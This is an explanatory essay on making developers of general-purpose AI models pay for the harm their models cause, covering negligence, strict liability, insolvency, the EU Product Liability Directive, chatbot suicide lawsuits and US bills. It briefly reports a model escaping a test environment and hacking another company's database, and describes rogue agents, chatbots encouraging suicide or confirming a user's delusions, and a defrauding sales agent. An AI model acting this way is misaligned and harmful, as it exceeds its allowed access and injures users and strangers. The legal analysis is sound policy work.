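# Designing liability so that AI developers bear the cost of harms from general-purpose models

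## Why developers may not bear the cost of the harm they cause

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. Its purpose is to compensate victims, but it also gives companies that expect to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them. In artificial intelligence, the hard cases concern general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, from answering questions to writing software, and which companies build into many different products. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train and supply these models.

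A model can harm people who never bought or used it. Economists call such a loss an external cost. For example, when a factory leaks toxins into a river, the price of its goods leaves out the losses of the people downstream. Because other people bear those losses, the factory spends too little on preventing leaks. It also makes more goods than it would if its price covered all the costs. A company internalizes an external cost when it bears the full expected amount, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

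In *The limits of liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) sees AI risk largely as a problem of developers and their customers getting most of the benefit of more capable models while third parties, who have no choice in the matter, bear most of the risk.

People who buy electrical appliances are usually the ones a faulty appliance would hurt, so they want safe ones, and manufacturers pay for serious tests. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, doubts that customers will put the same pressure on developers of the most advanced AI. A rogue model that attacks an unrelated company's computers may harm neither its developer nor its user, so customer demand gives the developer little reason to prevent the attack. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, likewise finds that liability matters more for accidents to third parties than for accidents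 to customers, because market pressure protects third parties less.

### The chain from developer to bystander

Several companies may stand between the developer and the injured person. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customer questions. In an extended version of this example, a developer trains the model, and another company, the fine-tuner, trains it further to handle bookings and refunds. A travel agency, the deployer, puts the chatbot on its website. A user asks about cancelling a trip, gets bad legal advice and loses the price of a flight.

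Suppose the chatbot can also send cancellations itself, and it sends a batch of them to a guesthouse with a name similar to that of the hotel it should have contacted. The guesthouse releases the rooms and loses the income. Its owner is not a party to any contract in the chain. Legal action is the owner's only recourse, whereas an unhappy user can go to another agency and an unhappy agency can switch to another model.

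### Care and activity

A company influences the harm it causes by deciding how carefully to act and how much of an activity to undertake. The economist Steven Shavell illustrated this distinction with drivers in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A driver can take care by driving slowly and attentively, and can lower the level of activity by staying at home. Careful driving still kills some pedestrians, so every extra mile adds to the expected harm to others. For an AI developer, care includes testing a model before release and watching how people use it. The level of activity is how many models it releases, how many customers it supplies, and what powers to act the models have.

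Negligence, the usual legal rule, makes a defendant liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, so it gives a company a reason to be careful but not to limit how often it does something risky. Shavell (2005) models this in the survey *Liability for Accidents*. Let x be the company's spending on care each time it does something risky, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, and the activity should expand only while one more unit brings a benefit larger than that sum. A company that takes reasonable care under negligence pays only x, so it expands until the benefit of one more unit falls to x, and strangers bear the expected harm, p(x)h. Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, makes the company pay for the harm as well, so its expected cost is the same as society's.

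Shavell adds that the excess activity is more serious when more expected harm remains after reasonable care. For general-purpose models, the remaining harm could be large, since nobody yet knows how to make one reliably safe.

### The running example

Suppose a developer's model has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm to strangers. Safeguards costing $30 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. The developer has $2 billion in reachable assets, which is the amount creditors and victims could collect if it failed. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Assume for now that a court would make the developer pay for any harm its model caused, whether or not the developer had been careless.

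| Per year | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 2% | 1% | |
| Expected harm to others | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expected payment by the developer | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost of the safeguards | none | $30 million | |

Spending $30 million to avoid $100 million of expected harm is worthwhile for society. But the developer can lose at most $2 billion, and the victims bear the other $8 billion of the loss. The same spending would therefore save the developer only $20 million in expected payments, so it declines, even though it may fully understand the danger.

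The safeguards reduce the probability of an accident by one percentage point, so to the developer they are worth 1% of what it stands to lose. They are worth $30 million if the developer would certainly lose $3 billion in an accident, and less if victims might not collect. A real company has other reasons to be careful, such as its reputation and survival, but the example leaves them out to isolate the effect of the law.

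Developers who expect to pay for only part of the harm may also run models that cost society more than they are worth. In the same example, suppose the model is worth $80 million a year after ordinary costs, and the developer captures all of that value. Even with safeguards, the model costs society $130 million a year ($30 million for the safeguards and $100 million in remaining expected harm), so nobody should run it. But the developer expects to pay only $40 million a year without safeguards, so it runs the model at a profit.

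### Assets that run out

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award. The standard economic account is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In its model, an injurer whose assets are smaller than the harm weighs the cost of care against the possible loss of those assets and ignores the rest of the harm. Someone with $30,000 therefore treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Under strict liability, an injurer with very low assets takes no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

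Shavell describes a consequence for each of the two decisions above. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, even when it should not. It may then spend too little on running the plant safely. Limited assets also discourage buying insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. For the developer in the running example, the share is four-fifths, so the developer has little reason to insure voluntarily.

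A later refinement shows that the risk of bankruptcy can also encourage spending on care. Money spent on care is money that victims could otherwise have collected, so a company that might go bankrupt in effect gets a discount on care. Trout reports this result along with Shavell's answer that the discount shrinks as the accident becomes less likely. In the running example, the discount is 1% of $30 million, or $300,000 a year, which is too small to change the outcome. Trout also cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect.

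Whether AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout considers a loss of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay it. Start-ups looked far less able to pay. Much of their value lies in software, know-how and staff, which creditors cannot easily sell, so victims may collect little even from a start-up with a high valuation. Trout's company figures date from mid-2025, however, and the leading start-ups have grown enormously since then, so some may now be able to cover a loss of that size as reliably as the large companies.

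No company has enough assets to pay for the worst cases. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and raises the possibility of an AI system helping to spread something more destructive. A company with $2 trillion to lose would bear an eighth of a $16 trillion loss, a smaller fraction than the developer in the running example would bear.

### Fault that cannot be proved

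A shortage of assets is one of four reasons a company may not bear the cost of an accident it causes. A second is the difficulty of proving fault, which a negligence rule requires. Yet Shavell found the judgment-proof problem milder under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose, in the running example, that courts would treat the safeguards as reasonable care. A developer that installs them then owes nothing if the accident happens anyway. Without them it expects to pay $40 million a year, so it spends $30 million on the safeguards to avoid that liability. Under this rule, having $1.5 billion at stake would be enough to make the developer install them.

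A negligence rule works only if courts apply it correctly. Under strict liability, a court needs to observe the harm. Under negligence, as Shavell points out in the 2005 survey, it must also determine the right level of care and observe what the defendant did. If victims could prove fault against a careless developer with $2 billion in fewer than three cases out of four, the developer's expected payment would fall below $30 million and it would drop the safeguards. Courts cannot assess some precautions at all, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, which is Shavell's example. A legal standard can't include such precautions, so a defendant can neglect them without being held liable. How hard a developer searched for dangerous behaviour before releasing a model seems to be, at least in part, a precaution of this kind.

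Even if courts never made mistakes, a negligence rule would not affect how much activity a developer undertakes, because a careful developer pays nothing towards the $100 million of expected harm that remains each year.

### Harm that nobody traces

Victims can collect only if they know whose model harmed them. The guesthouse owner may never learn that a chatbot sent the cancellations, let alone which company trained the model behind it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second International AI Safety Report that developers and regulators have trouble monitoring everything a model supports when it is used across many sectors. In other cases the harm can be traced to a developer, but only through a long chain of events. Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its model, which helps weaker rivals catch up and pushes the leaders to move faster with less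 caution. A court is unlikely to make the first developer pay for the harm that follows.

If the developer in the running example has ample assets but victims can trace the accident to it only one time in five, it pays $2 billion per accident on average. Installing the safeguards then reduces its expected liability by $20 million a year. Its incentive to install them is as weak as when it had only $2 billion and was certain to lose it all in an accident.

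Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that earlier writers used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms, and propose distinguishing injurers who are not caught from those who cannot pay. The distinction matters for remedies because a larger award can make up for the times a rich company escapes liability, but has no effect on a company that has already lost everything. The two problems can also combine. A developer with $4 billion is above the $3 billion threshold, but if victims trace only three accidents in five, the precaution saves it just $24 million a year, so the developer doesn't take it.

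### Contracts that move the loss

A court may place the loss on the developer and a contract may then move it elsewhere. Take a developer rich enough to pay the whole $10 billion. Its standard terms contain an indemnity clause, by which one company agrees to cover another's liability, and the clause makes deployers pay four-fifths of any damages. If they can pay, the developer is left with $2 billion of the loss and, once more, a saving of $20 million. (If they go bankrupt first, the clause is worth little and the loss returns to the developer.)

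A developer that raises prices to cover expected damages still has an incentive to prevent accidents, because having fewer of them saves it money. The higher price also reduces excessive use of the model. Contract terms weaken the developer's incentive when they relieve it of the loss whether or not it took care.

A travel agency that must cover the cost of accidents should pay less for a riskier model, so the developer might lose in fees some or all of what it saves in damages. Tsoy analyses a version of this bargain in which deployers bear all the accident costs. The developer still invests in safety because a safer model earns it higher fees, but it may invest too little because it does not collect the whole gain. With flat subscription fees, its return is multiplied by its bargaining power, a number between zero and one. Applying this to the running example, if deployers bore the full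 $10 billion and the developer had a quarter of the bargaining power, it would recover only $25 million of the $100 million saved and would decline to make the investment. Tsoy finds a similar outcome when the developer is liable.

The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, so it doesn't establish what would happen after a $10 billion accident. It also assumes that agencies bear the cost of every accident, but a real agency won't if the guesthouse owner never finds it.

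### What liability does not pay for

One problem would remain even if all four leaks were closed. Suppose a research programme costing $150 million a year would halve the risk at four developers, each in the position of the running example but with ample assets. Each would save $100 million, or $400 million in total, but no developer will spend $150 million to save $100 million. Each would rather wait for another to pay and then use the result.

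Safety research of this kind is a public good, because one company's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others, and once an idea is known it is hard to stop others from using it. Weil therefore treats the shortage of safety research as a separate market failure from the risk to third parties, and suggests prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy to address it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds the same pattern in checking AI systems, where a company that deploys AI pays the full cost of its checks but everyone benefits from the tools and knowledge they produce. The remedies it lists include strict liability and mandatory insurance, which should lead a company to check its own systems more. Others will benefit from some of that work, but these remedies give the company no reason to take into account the accidents it helps other companies avoid.

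Weil also concedes that a foreign developer may have few assets in the country where the injuries occur, and that governments are often immune from suit and their officials respond to political pressure more than to damages. Given these limits, researchers disagree about how much to rely on liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulators write proper rules, while Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that it addresses the core policy problem directly. On the arithmetic above, the strength of Weil's position depends on how effectively developers can be made to pay for the harm they cause.

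Lawmakers have four main instruments for making developers bear the cost of harm. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. A fine based on revenue takes a percentage of a company's sales when it breaks a rule, even if no victim sues. Compulsory insurance provides an insurer's money for losses that the developer could not pay. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares it with requiring companies to hold a minimum of assets. Bonds set money aside before any accident, either from the developer or from outside investors, as in the catastrophe bonds that *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes for extreme AI risks.

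## Establishing what developers already pay under negligence and product liability law

Any of these instruments would add to law that already makes developers pay for some accidents. The US government is relying on that law. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks expect existing liability rules to work better than new ones. Legal experts doubt the existing rules are strong enough. Few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) causes damage.

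In the United States, an injured stranger would mostly rely on tort law, which judges in each state have built up case by case. The two main kinds of claim are negligence and product liability, which covers harm caused by a defect in a product. Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026).

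### Proving negligence

To win a negligence case, a claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind for which courts award damages.

A duty of care is easy to establish when someone is physically hurt, because anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of injury must take reasonable care. Neighbours hurt when a model mismanages a chemical plant could therefore establish a duty. The guesthouse owner whose bookings the travel chatbot cancelled probably could not, because the cancellations injured nobody and damaged no property, and negligence law protects people from purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Without a duty, the claim would fail, and the court would not consider how the developer had tested the model.

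Breach means a failure to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. The safeguards in the running example cost $30 million a year and prevent $100 million of expected harm, so leaving them out is negligent. Jurors seldom have such clear figures, and they have to learn what the developer knew and which tests it ran, mostly from its own files and from expert witnesses. Claimants can demand those files before trial, but doing so is slow and expensive.

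Causation can be hard to prove because the claimant must show that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided if the developer had taken care. In the running example, the safeguards cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, so they would prevent half of all accidents. A victim who has only that statistic recovers nothing, even though the developer was plainly careless, because the test requires more than half. If the safeguards cut the chance to 0.9%, they would prevent 55% of accidents, and the same victim could recover full damages. Records of what the model did may show that a missing filter would have stopped the accident, but the developer or deployer usually holds those records.

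The harm must also be a foreseeable result of the carelessness. This is especially hard to show when a criminal misuses a model, because courts sometimes hold that a deliberate crime breaks the causal link between the carelessness and the harm. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned US senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious misuse. In California, defendants can no longer escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

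Even a successful claimant recovers only for the kinds of harm that the law recognises. Suppose the developer in the running example had enough assets to pay any damages, but only a tenth of the $10 billion loss came from injury, property damage and their direct consequences. Without the safeguards, it would expect to pay $20 million a year. The safeguards cost more than that, so it would leave them out. A large computer attack could have this result, since much of the loss would come from interrupted business rather than injury or property damage.

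### Safety standards as evidence of care

To help jurors decide what reasonable care requires, a claimant can show them what other companies do, what a standards body recommends and what the developer itself promised. The US standards agency, NIST, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and leading developers publish their own safety frameworks describing how they test for and respond to dangerous capabilities. California and New York now require frameworks of this kind from developers of the most advanced models. Only the attorney general can enforce California's statute, but any claimant's lawyer can ask why a developer skipped a test described in its framework.

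In most states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of accident that occurred. Breaking a voluntary standard or a company policy is only evidence that jurors may consider. Following the usual practice helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held a tugboat company liable for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, although tugboats did not yet generally carry them.

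The developer with $2 billion in reachable assets installs the safeguards only if victims can prove carelessness in at least three out of four cases. If a clear, published standard raised victims' success rate from two in three to four in five, the developer would install the safeguards.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Most scholars of AI liability have wanted to replace negligence, often with something stricter. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, gives a qualified defence of negligence based on what general-purpose models can do. The same model may write software, advise a patient and negotiate a purchase, and it can be a tool in one setting and an agent in another. A duty to take reasonable care fits all of these uses, whereas specialised rules are designed for a narrower kind of activity.

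Negligence also covers more of a developer's own conduct than product liability, which depends on commercial sale or distribution. A developer can cause harm without selling anything, for example by using a risky model internally, failing to stop thieves from copying the model, or releasing it free for anyone to download. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. Product liability would miss many such cases. It would also miss cases where the model works exactly as designed but the developer carelessly entrusts it to someone dangerous.

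Ramakrishnan also argues that a rule stricter than negligence might lead a developer to withhold useful capabilities, because it would pay for harm to strangers but earn nothing from the benefits they receive. For instance, a model that finds flaws in widely used software can protect millions of people who never pay the developer. Under negligence, a court can count such benefits when it decides what was reasonable.

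In the running example, the model was worth $80 million a year to its developer and cost society $130 million even with the safeguards, so nobody should have run it. Suppose it also brings strangers $100 million a year in benefits. Society now gains $50 million a year, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $50 million and shut the model down. Under negligence, the developer would pay only for the safeguards and keep the model running. However, it would do the same if strangers gained only $20 million, in which case the model would cost society more than it was worth. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the size of the benefits to strangers, which is very hard to estimate.

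Ramakrishnan sees serious conceptual difficulties in holding developers liable for a model's wrongs as employers are for their employees' wrongs. Product liability focuses on the finished product and on consumers, which could distract jurors from the developer's procedures and from everyone else the model affects.

The defence is qualified because negligence law currently leaves some victims without a remedy. If a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer, or a chatbot causes a child severe distress through sexualised conversations, neither the developer nor anyone else owes the victim a duty. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole" and proposes a duty, borrowed from the law on deliberate wrongs, that would require developers to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This would not help the guesthouse owner,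 because the agent cancelled the wrong booking by mistake. Ramakrishnan also suggests a duty based on the safety that consumers and third parties can clearly expect, which might help the owner.

Carelessness can also be hard to prove. When a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the behaviour itself suggests that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan thinks the family could probably find more evidence, but the cost and uncertainty of looking for it reduce the settlement they can expect and may stop them from suing. The article therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. A claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Courts might identify a malfunction by asking whether a human who did the same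 thing would have committed a crime or intentional tort. They could also look at the public's clear expectations of safety, or at how the developer meant the model to behave.

Even with better rules of proof, the threat of lawsuits would discourage developers from looking for dangers and publishing what they find, because claimants can later use the records of an investigation against them. This is especially worrying because society depends on developers for much of its knowledge of the risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough without regulation, under which government bodies or independent experts would make sure developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

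### When a model is a defective product

Product liability could reduce what claimants must prove about a developer's carelessness, but it applies only if a model is a product. The traditional American definition covers tangible goods, and courts have often treated information and services differently. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. Congress could settle the question for AI by passing the AI LEAD Act, which would make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary.

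American law recognises defects in manufacturing, warnings and design. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, and Ramakrishnan doubts that this category suits a model's bad behaviour. A warning defect is missing or inadequate information about a danger, but a better warning to users may do little for bystanders. Most claims for harm to bystanders would therefore concern design.

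Some states ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. More often, courts compare risks and benefits and require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a change that was available when the product went on sale and would have made it safer at an acceptable cost without ruining it. The claimant doesn't have to build the safer version. An expert can point to a competitor's model that refuses dangerous requests, an earlier version that behaved better, or a filter that the developer tested and left out. The developer may reply that the filter would also have blocked legitimate requests. California lets claimants use either test. Under its risk-benefit test, once claimants show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

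Because models also change after release, the claimant may have to prove which version caused the harm. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* observes that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after taking in new data.

The safeguards in the running example would count as a reasonable alternative design because they cost less than the harm they prevent. Courts make the same comparison in negligence cases, so American product liability is often less strict in design cases than its reputation suggests. A developer that installed the safeguards would usually owe nothing for the accidents that still happened, which would continue to cost strangers $100 million a year.

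Ramakrishnan is hopeful that product liability law could help a customer whom a sales agent defrauds, since consumers' expectations of safety help define a defect. But American courts have generally refused to award damages for purely financial losses under product liability law, so the guesthouse owner's claim would probably fail here as well.

### The chatbot injury cases

A federal court in Florida was the first to rule on whether a chatbot can be a product. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed, including the negligence and product liability claims. The judge treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned design defects, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where it concerned the ideas expressed in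 conversations. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

The ruling did not decide whether the companies were careless or caused the death, because a judge at this stage assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle the case and four related ones.

The suits against OpenAI make similar claims about ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued in California in August 2025, and seven more suits followed on one day in November. In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI blamed their son's misuse of ChatGPT. In December, First County Bank sued on behalf of the estate of a woman whose son had killed her. The bank alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was conspiring against him. Like the guesthouse owner, she was a stranger to the developer,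 but her death is a kind of harm that negligence law recognises. That month, the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) noted that no court had yet decided liability in the chatbot litigation.

Claimants in the chatbot cases have an easier task than most strangers harmed by a model would. The user's conversations are often on record, someone has died or been seriously injured, and the company that trained the model usually also runs the product. Someone harmed by an agent may have none of these advantages if several contracts separate the agent from its developer.

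### The revised EU directive

American courts are still debating whether software is a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats all software as one, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. AI developers, which EU law calls providers, count as manufacturers and must pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were careful. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and has separate rules for components and modified products.

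A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Claimants don't have to present an alternative design. Courts consider the product's foreseeable uses, the safety rules that apply to it, and its ability to keep learning after release. A developer that still controls a model through updates can be liable for defects that appear later.

Under the EU's product liability directive, a manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Member states may remove this defence. It is uncertain how far the defence would protect AI developers, because the directive's preamble states that a manufacturer remains liable when it designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour.

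The directive does not cap damages, but it covers only certain kinds of loss and allows only individuals, not companies, to claim.

| Type of loss | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm | Distress that is not a recognised condition |
| Property | Private property, including things also used for work | Property used only for work, and the defective product itself |
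| Data | Destroyed or corrupted private data | Data used for work |
| Money | Losses that follow from the covered harm | Purely economic loss |
| Rights | | Discrimination or loss of privacy with no other covered harm |

A child who developed a recognised psychological condition after sexualised conversations with a chatbot could therefore claim compensation under the directive, but might recover nothing under American negligence law. The guesthouse owner would still recover nothing under the directive, because the loss was purely economic.

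Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. The last rule resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal but goes further, since an American jury would be allowed, but not required, to infer carelessness.

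If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The effect of the lower standard of proof will depend largely on how national courts interpret "likely", especially for models that even their developers do not fully understand.

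Losses outside the directive fall under national law. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. In most cases, though, a claimant under national law has to prove fault.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made these claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, and could have presumed carelessness if the company refused. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care and that the AI's output had caused the damage, the court would often have presumed that the carelessness led to the output, provided this was reasonably likely.

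Businesses could have used the proposed rules, which would have applied to any kind of damage that national law covers. French law, for example, allows claims for purely economic loss, while German law usually does not, so a guesthouse owner in France would have gained more from the proposal than one in Germany.

### Two proposals in Congress

Hacking by AI agents has exposed a gap in American law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, was written with human offenders in mind. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the need to prove intent could limit the use of such laws against AI companies. The Act also lets hacking victims sue for their losses, but it expressly bars claims for negligent software design.

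Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the statute. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) summarises its terms. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

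The bill's test for developers is close to ordinary negligence, so a careful developer would still pay nothing for attacks its safeguards failed to stop. The bill would mainly help by letting a hacked company recover financial losses that negligence law often leaves out. Criminal penalties could also influence people who have little to fear from the company's bankruptcy, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. None of this would help the guesthouse owner, because sending a mistaken cancellation is not hacking.

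On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft for comment of a bill aimed more directly at strangers. The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). It would help the guesthouse owner only if the final version allowed claims for purely financial loss. If victims still had to prove carelessness, they would still bear any harm that occurs despite reasonable precautions.

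### Harms that still go unpaid

Under existing law, victims are likely to bear all or most of the following losses:

- purely financial losses like the guesthouse owner's, in most American states and under the EU directive
- serious emotional harm without physical injury in the United States, outside narrow exceptions
- damage to business data and to property used only for work in the EU, unless national law provides a claim
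- accidents that happen in the United States despite reasonable care, which make up $100 million a year of expected harm in the running example
- harm that victims cannot trace to a developer, or cannot show that better precautions would have prevented
- any part of the damages that exceeds what the developer can pay

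## Deciding whether developers should pay without proof of fault

Strict liability would most directly address the unpaid losses that occur even when developers take reasonable care. Victims would also not have to prove carelessness. American judges could impose strict liability without a statute, because they already apply it to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals.

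### Abnormally dangerous activities

The doctrine grew out of *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case about a mill owner whose new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine. The owner had not been careless but had to pay anyway. American courts now ask whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, defines this as an activity that creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that is not in common usage. If a lorry full of dynamite explodes, the company responsible pays without proof of fault, but if the lorry runs over a pedestrian, ordinary negligence law applies because any lorry poses that risk.

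Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts should treat the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, in the same way because nobody knows how to make a powerful model reliably do what its developer intends. A developer can follow every established practice and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. Negligence law offers victims little help in such a case. If a developer runs all the standard tests and a criminal then tricks the model into operating a huge internet scam, Weil expects the victims to lose, even if the engineers knew that their safeguards would probably fail.

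Strict liability might apply to AI developers in certain cases, according to a guide in Lawfare. But judges have been reluctant to extend it to new activities. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a rail tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and the clean-up cost almost $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the company that shipped the chemical strictly liable, because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak. Weil would answer that care isn't enough with AI. A developer would find this hard to dispute in court, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

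The requirement that the activity be uncommon may be harder to meet. Only a few companies train frontier models, but the *Restatement* treats power lines as being in common usage even where a single company runs them, because they reach almost every building. A judge could say the same of chatbots. Misuse is another obstacle. In the 1980s, several courts refused to apply the doctrine to handgun makers, reasoning that the danger came from what buyers did with the guns and not from making or selling them. Since the doctrine covers only physical harm, it would not help the guesthouse owner or most victims of a computer attack.

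A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues for strict liability at least where the harm comes from unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour. That would fit the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities better than strict liability for everything a model does. But a court would still have to distinguish AI from electricity and guns, and few trial judges are likely to do that unprompted. A legislature could instead declare the activity abnormally dangerous.

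### What changes when care no longer matters

Under strict liability, a victim still has to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that a missing precaution would have prevented it. In the running example, a claimant with only the accident statistics recovered nothing under negligence but would recover in full under strict liability, and the court would not need to examine what the developer tested.

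If claimants could always prove carelessness, strict liability would compare less favorably with negligence. The table shows how much developers of different wealth would save in expected damages in that case by adopting the safeguards, which cost $30 million a year.

| Reachable assets | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion or more | $100 million | $200 million |
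| $2 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| $100 million | $1 million | $2 million |

Installing the safeguards saves a developer more under negligence, because a careful developer owes nothing, so the developer with $2 billion installs them only under that rule. If a legislature introduced strict liability without also making sure that developers could pay, it might make that developer less careful. The richest developer installs the safeguards under either rule, provided negligence claimants win more than 15% of the time.

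For a rich developer, the case for strict liability depends mostly on decisions that a negligence court would never examine. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, illustrates this with an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the driver could have used a lighter car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to be equally narrow with AI. They would check that a developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built a model with those particular features when so little is known about how to control such a model.

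Suppose a rich developer has already installed the safeguards and could also use each model only internally for several months before releasing it. The delay costs $20 million a year and cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.7%, which reduces the expected harm to outsiders by $30 million. If no other developer waits that long, a court is unlikely to call a shorter wait careless, so the developer gains nothing from the delay under negligence. Under strict liability, the delay saves it $30 million in expected damages, so it waits. A developer with only $2 billion to pay damages would save just $6 million, less than the delay costs, so it would release the model early.

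Strict liability also affects whether a developer runs a model at all. A careful, rich developer would lose $50 million a year on the earlier model that cost society more than it was worth, so it would withdraw the model, or might instead remove its most dangerous powers, such as unsupervised access to other companies' computers. A judge would not have to decide which choice was reasonable.

### Benefits to others, misuse and small firms

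Critics fear that developers who pay for all the harm will withhold models that do more good than harm. Weil replies that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to continue at roughly the same pace, with customers paying higher prices. Liability would slow them down only when the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when society should want caution.

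This works for benefits that customers receive. If they gained $60 million a year beyond the current price, the developer in the last example could charge them the extra $50 million it needed. But it can't charge strangers, and Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence relies on benefits to strangers. A government could pay for those benefits directly, perhaps through bounties for the software flaws that a model finds, and leave the developer liable for the harm. That would keep the incentive to prevent accidents, which a weaker liability rule would sacrifice. Without such payments, strict liability would sometimes stop a model that was worth running.

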